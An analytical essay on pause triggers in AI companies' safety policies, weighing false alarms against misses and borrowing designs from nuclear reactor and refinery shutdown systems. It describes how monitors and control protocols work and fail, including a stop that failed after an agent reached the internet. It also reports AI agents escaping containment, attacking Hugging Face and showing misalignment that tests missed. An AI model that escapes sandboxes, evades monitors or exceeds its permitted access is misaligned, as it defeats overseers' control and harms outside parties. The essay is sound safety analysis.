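Competition had a more direct influence. An executive told TIME that one-sided commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic still promises to delay development under the new policy, but its promises depend mainly on its rivals' progress and safety measures. It will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has clear evidence that no competitor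 will soon have a similar model. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay its own model until it can match those measures.

Google DeepMind never firmly committed to pausing, so it had less to loosen. In its February 2025 framework, Google said that it might put development on hold, and that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on other companies. After Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning that spring, Google added more steps before the main threshold. In April 2026 it introduced a lower level that triggers an assessment when a risk becomes significant, before a model reaches a critical capability level. Google has not linked this change to the Gemini alarm.

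None of these revisions loosened a pause trigger after a false alarm, and there is no record of any of the three companies doing so. The closest case is Anthropic's plan to loosen the biology filters on Claude Fable 5, but those filters block individual answers rather than stop training, and this was also a recalibration.

The lack of a case is only weak evidence against premise 5, because AI companies have had such policies for about three years and only a few alarms have gone off. Quiet disabling would also be hard to detect, because an engineer can raise the threshold on an internal monitor without changing the published framework, just as Guam's settings were changed without any change to the FAA's official policy.

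### Tighter monitoring after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both made their triggers stricter after the break-ins of summer 2026, which were misses rather than false alarms. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of such severe misalignment. It has since added a misconfigured hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules, to see whether a model will break them.

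Nolan reports that Anthropic also built a monitor that scans a model's actions as it works. If an action looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, the monitor blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a hard trigger, but it stops only a single task.

OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. In August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

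OpenAI went further after an agent reached the internet in September and an automatic shutdown failed. It set out its current safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

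OpenAI expected Astra's stricter safeguards to cause false alarms and said it would keep adjusting them to reduce needless interruptions. If it publishes the error rates from before and after each adjustment, outsiders will be able to tell whether it is recalibrating the safeguards or just loosening them.

These changes count against a simple version of premise 5, in which triggers only get looser. They don't show that a company would accept a hard trigger on all its training, because a false alarm that ends one task disrupts very little. The changes are also only a few months old, and the companies may relax them once the incidents are further in the past.

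### When a true alarm is just as unwelcome

Companies may instead loosen triggers because the triggers stop work they want to do. A true alarm delays a launch at least as long as a false one, and probably longer, since the company must fix the problem before it can continue. If this is the main reason for loosening, more accurate tests would not prevent it.

Greater accuracy might not help much. The table compares the pauses that two tests would cause among 1,000 models: a perfect test and the one from the earlier examples, which flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones.

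| Share of models that are dangerous | True pauses | False pauses | All pauses | Pauses with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 67 | 20 |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 220 | 200 |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 475 | 500 |

If companies loosen a rule because it causes too many pauses, a perfect test would greatly reduce the pressure to loosen it when few models are dangerous. When half of the models are dangerous, a perfect test would cause slightly more pauses than the flawed one, because it would also catch the dangerous models that the flawed test missed. Higher rates of dangerous models are more plausible among new frontier models near a threshold.

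The two explanations also imply different timing. If false alarms are the cause, a company would loosen its rule after investigating some alarms and finding them false. If the cause is that the rule restricts the company, it would loosen the rule as its models approach the threshold, whether or not an alarm has gone off.

The record fits the second pattern better. OpenAI revised its framework when its models were close to the high-risk level. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 under that standard. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

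Loosening a threshold just as models approach it doesn't by itself prove a bad motive. A company learns most about a threshold at that point, so that is also when honest staff would notice that the rule was badly written. Anthropic's argument about insiders, for example, may be correct. The threat Anthropic had in mind was large numbers of people misusing a model, and a dishonest employee would add little to that.

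Karnofsky's account of the pressure to find Anthropic's models below the threshold is the strongest evidence from inside a company for the rival explanation, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. He also predicts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company making such a commitment only to look good would abandon it once it "would clearly bite". Neither the pressure nor the prediction depends on whether the alarm is false.

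The case of Astra counts against the strongest form of this explanation. In February 2026, Karnofsky did not believe that such a policy would lead any frontier company to slow its work significantly on its own. Six months later, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release after an alarm that proved true, so the trigger held even though it interfered with a major launch. This was an easier test than a year-long pause would be, because the delay lasted weeks and OpenAI was under scrutiny at the time over the attack on Hugging Face.

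OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August as its models approached the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If the new version requires less of a model at the Critical level, OpenAI will have loosened a trigger after a true alarm. Otherwise, the rival explanation will look weaker.

How hard a rule is to comply with explains the existing cases better than whether the alarm was false or whether the rule got in the way. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which it could manage, and OpenAI could make Astra safe enough to release within weeks. But Anthropic dropped a rule whose higher levels might have required protection against the most capable state attackers. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, calls its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

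The effect of accuracy also depends on who benefits from a true alarm. Controllers at Guam and the crew of the Deepwater Horizon had good reason to want true warnings. The false ones bothered them, so they would probably have left a more accurate system switched on. AI companies are in a similar position with monitors that detect their own agents escaping, because an escape harms the company too. Premise 5 is therefore most plausible for these monitors, and reducing their false alarms should help keep them in use.

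A capability threshold for misuse is different because the company pays for the pause and the benefit goes mostly to outsiders. Managers may find an accurate alarm as unwelcome as a false one, and they can usually change the rule.

Accurate alarms would still give such a threshold some protection. A company that wants to loosen a noisy trigger can blame the noise, as Anthropic partly did when it cited ambiguous thresholds. If the alarms were clearly true, the company would have to admit that it had decided to accept the danger, which would be much harder to defend to staff, customers and regulators.

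## Ways to cut false alarms while keeping the response automatic

Even if all five premises are true, hard triggers don't necessarily do more harm than good, because the premises describe only one design, in which a single noisy score stops all of a company's training. A company could reduce spurious pauses by handing the decision back to managers. It could also keep the pause automatic and make it harder to set off by mistake, or limit how much work each alarm stops.

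Refineries and chemical plants have long worked to cut false alarms while keeping their shutdowns automatic. Their shutdown systems close valves or cut off fuel as soon as a measurement, such as the pressure in a vessel, passes a limit, without waiting for anyone's approval. A false alarm causes a spurious trip, which is a shutdown when there was no danger, and the plant can lose days of production. The trip also creates some danger, because stopping and restarting a plant is riskier than running it steadily. Engineers therefore treat spurious trips as a fault to remove. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, requires designers to state the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips for each automatic shutdown.

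### Voting among tests

The most familiar method is voting. For example, a plant might use three sensors to measure the same pressure and shut down only if at least two read too high. A single faulty sensor then can't cause a false shutdown or prevent a necessary one.

An AI developer could do the same with three tests of hacking ability. Suppose each test has a 5% false-positive rate and a 10% miss rate, and the tests err independently. If e is the error rate of one test, the chance that at least two of three are wrong is 3e²(1 − e) + e³. The combined false-positive rate is therefore about 0.7%, and the combined miss rate is 2.8%.

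| Pause if the alarm goes off in... | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| the only test | 5% | 10% |
| either of two tests | 9.8% | 1% |
| both of two tests | 0.25% | 19% |
| at least two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| all three | 0.01% | 27% |

Two-of-three voting produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than a single test. Requiring two out of two tests to flag a model almost eliminates false alarms but nearly doubles the misses, which is a bad trade if misses are expensive. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, a false pause costs $50 million and a miss costs $5 billion. Errors would cost about $12.5 billion in total with a single test, about $3.2 billion with two-of-three voting, and about $19 billion if two out of two tests had to flag a model.

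These figures hold only if the tests' errors are independent, which they would not be if some of each test's errors came from a cause that affects all the tests at once.

| Share of errors that all tests have in common | Two of three: false positives | Two of three: misses | Both of two: false positives | Both of two: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 2.8% | 0.25% | 19% |
| A fifth | 1.5% | 3.9% | 1.2% | 17% |
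| Half | 2.7% | 5.8% | 2.6% | 15% |
| All | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Two-of-three voting, which raises an alarm only when at least two of three tests do, only roughly halves the false alarms of a single test if half of the errors are shared. When 2% of models are dangerous, 27% of a single test's alarms are true. With voting, that share rises to about 42% if half of the errors are shared and 73% if the errors are independent.

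AI tests probably share many errors. One team often runs several tests with the same scaffold and similar prompts, so poor elicitation causes all of them to miss an ability. The same faulty grader may count failed attacks as successes in every test, and a model that recognises one test may recognise the others. Three hacking benchmarks run by the same team may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

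A developer would gain more from votes based on different kinds of evidence, such as its own benchmark, an outside evaluator's test with a separate scaffold, and a trial in which experts direct the model against hardened systems. But this approach is expensive and slow. A careful outside evaluation takes a week or more, and the vote can't be complete until the slowest test is finished.

The rule also has to cover tests that fail to produce a usable result. If a broken test counts as a vote to pause, an alarm from either of the other two triggers a pause, and the false-positive rate rises to 9.8%. If it counts as a vote to continue, a pause requires alarms from both of the others, and the miss rate rises to 19%. A developer that hasn't decided this before a test breaks will have to choose between those error rates while a launch is waiting.

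### How American reactors reduced unplanned trips

Nuclear reactors also have hard triggers. When measurements pass set limits, a reactor trip inserts control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. Many American plants have always required two of three or two of four sensor channels to agree before a trip. Even so, the average American reactor had roughly five or six unplanned trips a year in the early 1980s. By the late 1990s, it had fewer than one a year.

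In most of the early trips, a pump or valve failed and the trip system responded as designed to a real drop in the plant's water level, not to a sensor error. Operators could often have restored the level in time, though. The system that feeds water to the steam generators caused more trips than any other, so plants installed better controls for it that could tolerate the loss of a sensor.

Engineers also changed the triggers. At low power, a falling water level becomes dangerous more slowly, so some plants added a short delay before the trip to give the level time to recover. Many plants had tripped the reactor whenever the turbine stopped, even at low power, so they raised the power level below which the reactor could keep running without the turbine.

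Routine testing caused further trips. When technicians tested one channel of a two-of-three system, they usually set it to "tripped", and a single false reading from another channel was then enough to shut down the reactor. After studying the channels' reliability, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let plants test many of them every three months instead of every month. Some plants also got permission to bypass a channel while testing it.

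The industry had plenty of data, because about 90 reactors were producing several hundred trips a year and operators had to look for the cause of each one before restarting. Groups of owners with similar reactors compared the causes. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, tracked each plant's trips and set targets. Since 2000, the NRC has increased its oversight of any plant with more than three unplanned trips per 7,000 hours (about 290 days) of operation.

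The plants cut unplanned trips by more than four-fifths while keeping the trip automatic. This is good evidence that a hard trigger can cause fewer needless stops without giving way to human judgement. Serious events became rarer over the same years, so the plants don't seem to have reduced trips by accepting more danger, though better equipment and training would have reduced both trips and serious events.

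AI companies can copy the nuclear industry's methods more easily than its results. Reactor designers can calculate how hot the fuel may get before it melts, but there is no known way to work out how many hacking tasks a model must solve before it is dangerous. An AI company that pauses once or twice a year would also need centuries to collect as many cases as the nuclear industry got in a single year.

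The NRC's count of trips includes those that operators start by hand, and some people in the industry worried that operators would hesitate to shut down a reactor if doing so counted against the plant. Counting an AI company's pauses would similarly tempt the company to delay pausing, unless the regulator counted only pauses that an investigation had found to be spurious.

### An early alert followed by a better test

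A developer can also use a quick test to decide which models need a careful one. The developer sets the quick test's alert threshold low enough to catch almost every dangerous model. A model that crosses the threshold gets the careful test, and only the careful test can start a pause.

Suppose the quick test flags 98% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, while the careful test flags 95% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models of which 20 are dangerous, the quick test would flag about 216 for the careful test. The careful test would then cause about 19 true pauses and 4 false ones, compared with 18 true and 49 false for the single test in the earlier example. As with voting, the improvement is smaller if both tests make the same mistakes.

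Developers already build monitors this way. Anthropic tried detecting jailbreaks with simple probes, which read a model's internal activity while it works. The probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation, and they worked well as a first stage before a stronger classifier. Anthropic said the method needed more testing against attackers who adapt to it.

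The drawback of two stages is that the model may become more dangerous while the careful test runs. For example, one proposal would halt development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, or about 330 hours of work. If the careful test takes two weeks and horizons double every three and a half months, the horizon will grow by about 10% during the test. The quick reading may also be only half of the true value. To be reasonably sure of finishing in time, the developer would have to set the alert that starts the careful test at about 150 hours. Most of that margin is for measurement error rather than delay.

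An alert also lets a company postpone a pause by investigating for as long as it likes, so the rule stays automatic only if it sets a deadline. The pause would begin if the model had not passed the careful test within, say, three weeks of the alert. Slow testing would then trigger pauses for some safe models, which gives the company a reason to hire enough testers.

### Narrow holds before wide pauses

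An automatic trigger can stop as little as possible at first, and stop more only if the alarm isn't cleared. For example, a monitor might first hold only the job that set it off. If two such holds involving the same model stayed unresolved for a day, all work with that model would stop. If the problem appeared in a second model, all training would stop.

Holding only some of the machines greatly lowers the cost of a false alarm. At the imaginary company whose computers cost $5 million a day, a hundred one-hour holds on 1% of the machines would cost about as much as stopping everything for one hour.

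OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a monitor that follows everything a long-running model does in a session. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause that single session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI developed this design during a wider pause. In limited internal use, the model had failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused all access to it. It restored limited access after building new tests, improving the model's behaviour and adding the monitor. Being able to stop individual sessions made it easier for OpenAI to lift the wider pause.

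One weakness of narrow holds is that a danger may involve many jobs at once. When hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, stopping one would have left the rest running, so the rule for widening a hold matters more than the hold itself. The other weakness is that someone has to release the job, and a user who wants a task finished has the same conflict of interest as a manager who wants a model launched. That may be acceptable for a routine alert, but after a serious one the company could require approval from someone who doesn't depend on the result.

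Holds work when an agent misbehaves in one job. They are less suited to cases where a test shows that a model could help design a weapon, because that danger isn't confined to a single job. The smallest useful response then may be to withhold the model's release while training continues.

### A stated false-alarm budget

A developer can decide in advance how many false alarms it will accept and set the threshold to match. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested how well this works for monitors that read an AI agent's internal activity.

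In one experiment, a monitor had to predict whether an agent would follow an instruction planted in the tool output it had just received. Gao ran each case ten times. When Gao set the monitor's threshold to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. Yet it did well by the usual measure, giving a random unsafe attempt a higher score than a random safe one 92% of the time.

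The main monitors' thresholds were also set for a 10% false-alarm rate, but the monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases and considered the 38 in the test too few for firm conclusions. On two other benchmarks, monitors set for a 5% false-alarm rate caught 64% and 72% of the cases they were meant to find.

The results show why a false-alarm budget has to come with a detection rate. A company's claim that its monitor almost never raises a false alarm could be true just because the monitor almost never raises any alarm.

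Whoever sets a budget also has to specify whether it applies to attempts or whole tasks. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of attempts will wrongly flag about 40% of tasks if each task involves ten independent attempts. If people review whole tasks, their workload depends on the 40% figure.

Setting a threshold that keeps false alarms within a given budget can take many safe examples. Suppose a developer scores m independent safe cases and sets the threshold at the highest score. For a 5% budget, that threshold is too low if more than 5% of all safe cases would exceed it. The chance of this is at most 0.95<sup>m</sup>, which falls below 5% only when m reaches 59. For a 1% budget, getting the chance below 5% takes 299 cases. Another of Gao's experiments had only 23, too few even for a 10% budget, so the method set no threshold.

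A company can easily collect 59 harmless agent sessions but not 59 independent safe frontier models, because it makes only a few models a year and successive versions resemble each other. For capability thresholds, it therefore has to base the false-alarm budget on estimates, and it can check that budget only against the pauses that follow.

That check is weak at first. Suppose a company budgets for one false pause of all training every five years, and its estimate is right. It still has a 26% chance of two or more in the first five years, and an 8% chance of three or more. Two false pauses in quick succession would therefore be poor evidence that the threshold is wrong, even though they would look like a failure to managers. Publishing these odds in advance would make it harder to use bad luck as a reason to loosen the rule.

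### When a pause ends and when the threshold may change

A model whose score is close to the threshold can set off a trigger repeatedly. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks on average, and a company tests it weekly, pausing work when the score is above 60 and resuming when it is 60 or lower. If the score varies from run to run with a standard error of about 2.9 points, as in the earlier example, the company would start about 13 pauses a year.

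Engineers in process plants solve this with a deadband, a gap between the value that sets off an alarm and the lower value that clears it. ISA-18.2, the American alarm standard, suggests starting with a gap of 5% of the measuring range for flows and liquid levels, 2% for pressures and 1% for temperatures.

If the AI company resumed work only when the score fell to 55 or lower, it would start about three spurious pauses a year instead of 13. But each would last about 17 weeks on average, so work would be stopped for 88% of the year instead of 43%.

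A reset value is also poorly suited to capability scores, because a model doesn't usually lose an ability while its developer waits. Repeating the test until the score reaches 55 would only mean waiting for a lucky result. A reset value works better for something the company can improve during the pause. For example, it could pause when its safeguards stop fewer than 95% of test attacks and resume when they stop 97%. It could also pause when serious monitor alerts reach ten a week and resume after two weeks with fewer than five.

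The company will sometimes need to change the threshold, and the worst time is during an alarm, when staff know which change would end the pause. A rule could allow changes only on fixed dates, perhaps every three months, and apply them only to later alarms. American nuclear reactors have a stricter version, in which the main trip settings are part of the plant's licence and the owner has to ask the NRC before loosening one.

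Fixed dates for changing the rule are expensive when the test is faulty. If the dates are quarterly, an alarm at a random time comes, on average, about six and a half weeks before the next one. Idling all the imaginary company's machines for that long would cost about $230 million.

The company could avoid most of this by treating corrections differently from changes to the standard. If a grader accepted attacks that had failed, engineers could fix the grader at once, as long as they re-scored earlier models with the corrected grader and someone outside the project checked the work. A change to the standard, such as moving the threshold from 60 tasks to 65, would have to wait. Some cases will be hard to classify, such as a dispute over whether a task was unfair or merely easy, and the company should decide in advance who settles them.

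### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI described a system for monitoring its own models that combines several of these designs. Small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at each token (a short piece of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole session. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern.

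When a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, staff have 30 minutes from when the system pages them to show that the alert is false. Up to an hour can therefore pass between when the system first detects a possible breach and the pause, even if everyone follows the rule.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that had four layers by October: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews what the probes flag, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. Humans respond after that. OpenAI checks the system against recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has teams try to defeat it.

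Suppose a company uses these four layers to monitor agents that run a million sessions a month. The probes flag 1% of harmless sessions, the reviewer passes on 5% of those, and the two remaining layers each pass on 10% of what reaches them. About five false alarms a month would get through all four layers, compared with 10,000 from the probes alone. But if each layer catches 95% of the real dangers that reach it and the layers err independently, together they catch only 81%. If the layers tend to make the same mistakes, they will miss fewer dangers than this but let more false alarms through.

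OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate when it introduced the system in August. Its reported 20% computing overhead varies a lot by type of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total overhead.

If the monitored work took up half of the imaginary company's machines, monitoring would cost about $180 million a year, the same as leaving every machine idle for five weeks. A company that would otherwise lose less than that to false alarms and real incidents would be better off with a cruder monitor.

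The 30-minute rule is almost a hard trigger. According to The Next Web, the run stops if staff can't clear the alert in time, but OpenAI says only that it expects staff to stop it, so the pause still depends on someone acting. The rule's main strength is that the default is to pause when staff are still unsure about an alert.

OpenAI could make the rule fully automatic by having software stop the job after 30 minutes unless a named person had recorded why the alert was false. This would matter most at night or when many alerts arrive at once, because reviewers might not look in time. It would also stop some harmless jobs only because reviewers were busy, but those mistakes would do little harm because the rule covers single activities.

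### The automatic stop that failed

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got online, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by hand, about two and a half hours after the alert.

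TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives almost the same timing, with an alert within 15 minutes. If this alert had the highest priority, staff should have cleared it or paused the run within half an hour. They took about five times as long, possibly because they expected the software to have stopped the run already. An automatic response can make people less watchful, and then its failure does more damage than if they had never relied on it.

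OpenAI responded with the much wider pause that lasted until 1 October. TechSpot reports that the company would lift it only after validating its fixes and completing more adversarial testing. OpenAI also abandoned training the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment. If a stop had worked after 15 minutes, OpenAI might have lost only one run, though it would probably still have wanted to find out how the agent had got online.

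A similar failure occurred in 1983 at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The water level in a steam generator fell too low, and the protection system correctly signaled the reactor to shut down. Two circuit breakers should have opened to release the control rods, and either one would have been enough. Both stuck because the same type of part had been poorly maintained in each. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators found that the breakers had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual shutdown button at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

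Salem shows that a backup is worth little if it can fail for the same reason as the original. The NRC later had plants with such breakers automatically trigger a separate mechanism that could also open them. Salem also shows that a stopping mechanism can be broken without anyone knowing, and regular tests would reveal this. Suppose an AI company's stopping mechanism fails silently about once every two years, and engineers repair it whenever a test finds it broken. It will be out of order about 21% of the time if they test it once a year, but only about 2% of the time if they test it every month.

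Two days before OpenAI's stop failed, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order that, Stan reports, requires officials to promote a "kill switch" for frontier models and test it regularly. Such tests cause short, planned interruptions. They don't reduce false alarms, but they make sure the company gets some protection in return for tolerating them.

OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described the central system behind the company's 35-second stop. The system connects every research job in which a model produces output. The 35 seconds start with the decision to intervene, so they exclude the time monitors take to raise an alert and people take to decide. In September, a 35-second stop would have made a great difference only if someone had ordered it soon after the alert.

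Model output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. Many reactors work the same way, with magnets that hold up the control rods and let them fall when the power fails. Stopping by default protects against the kind of silent failure that kept the September run going, but it also means a fault in Control Room can cause a spurious pause of every research job at the company.

The cost of such faults should be modest if the system is reliable. If it worked 99.9% of the time, it would stop research output for about nine hours a year, which would cost the imaginary company a little under $2 million in idle machines. OpenAI could reduce that cost by running three copies of the controller and stopping work only when two of them fail, as long as the same fault can't disable all three.
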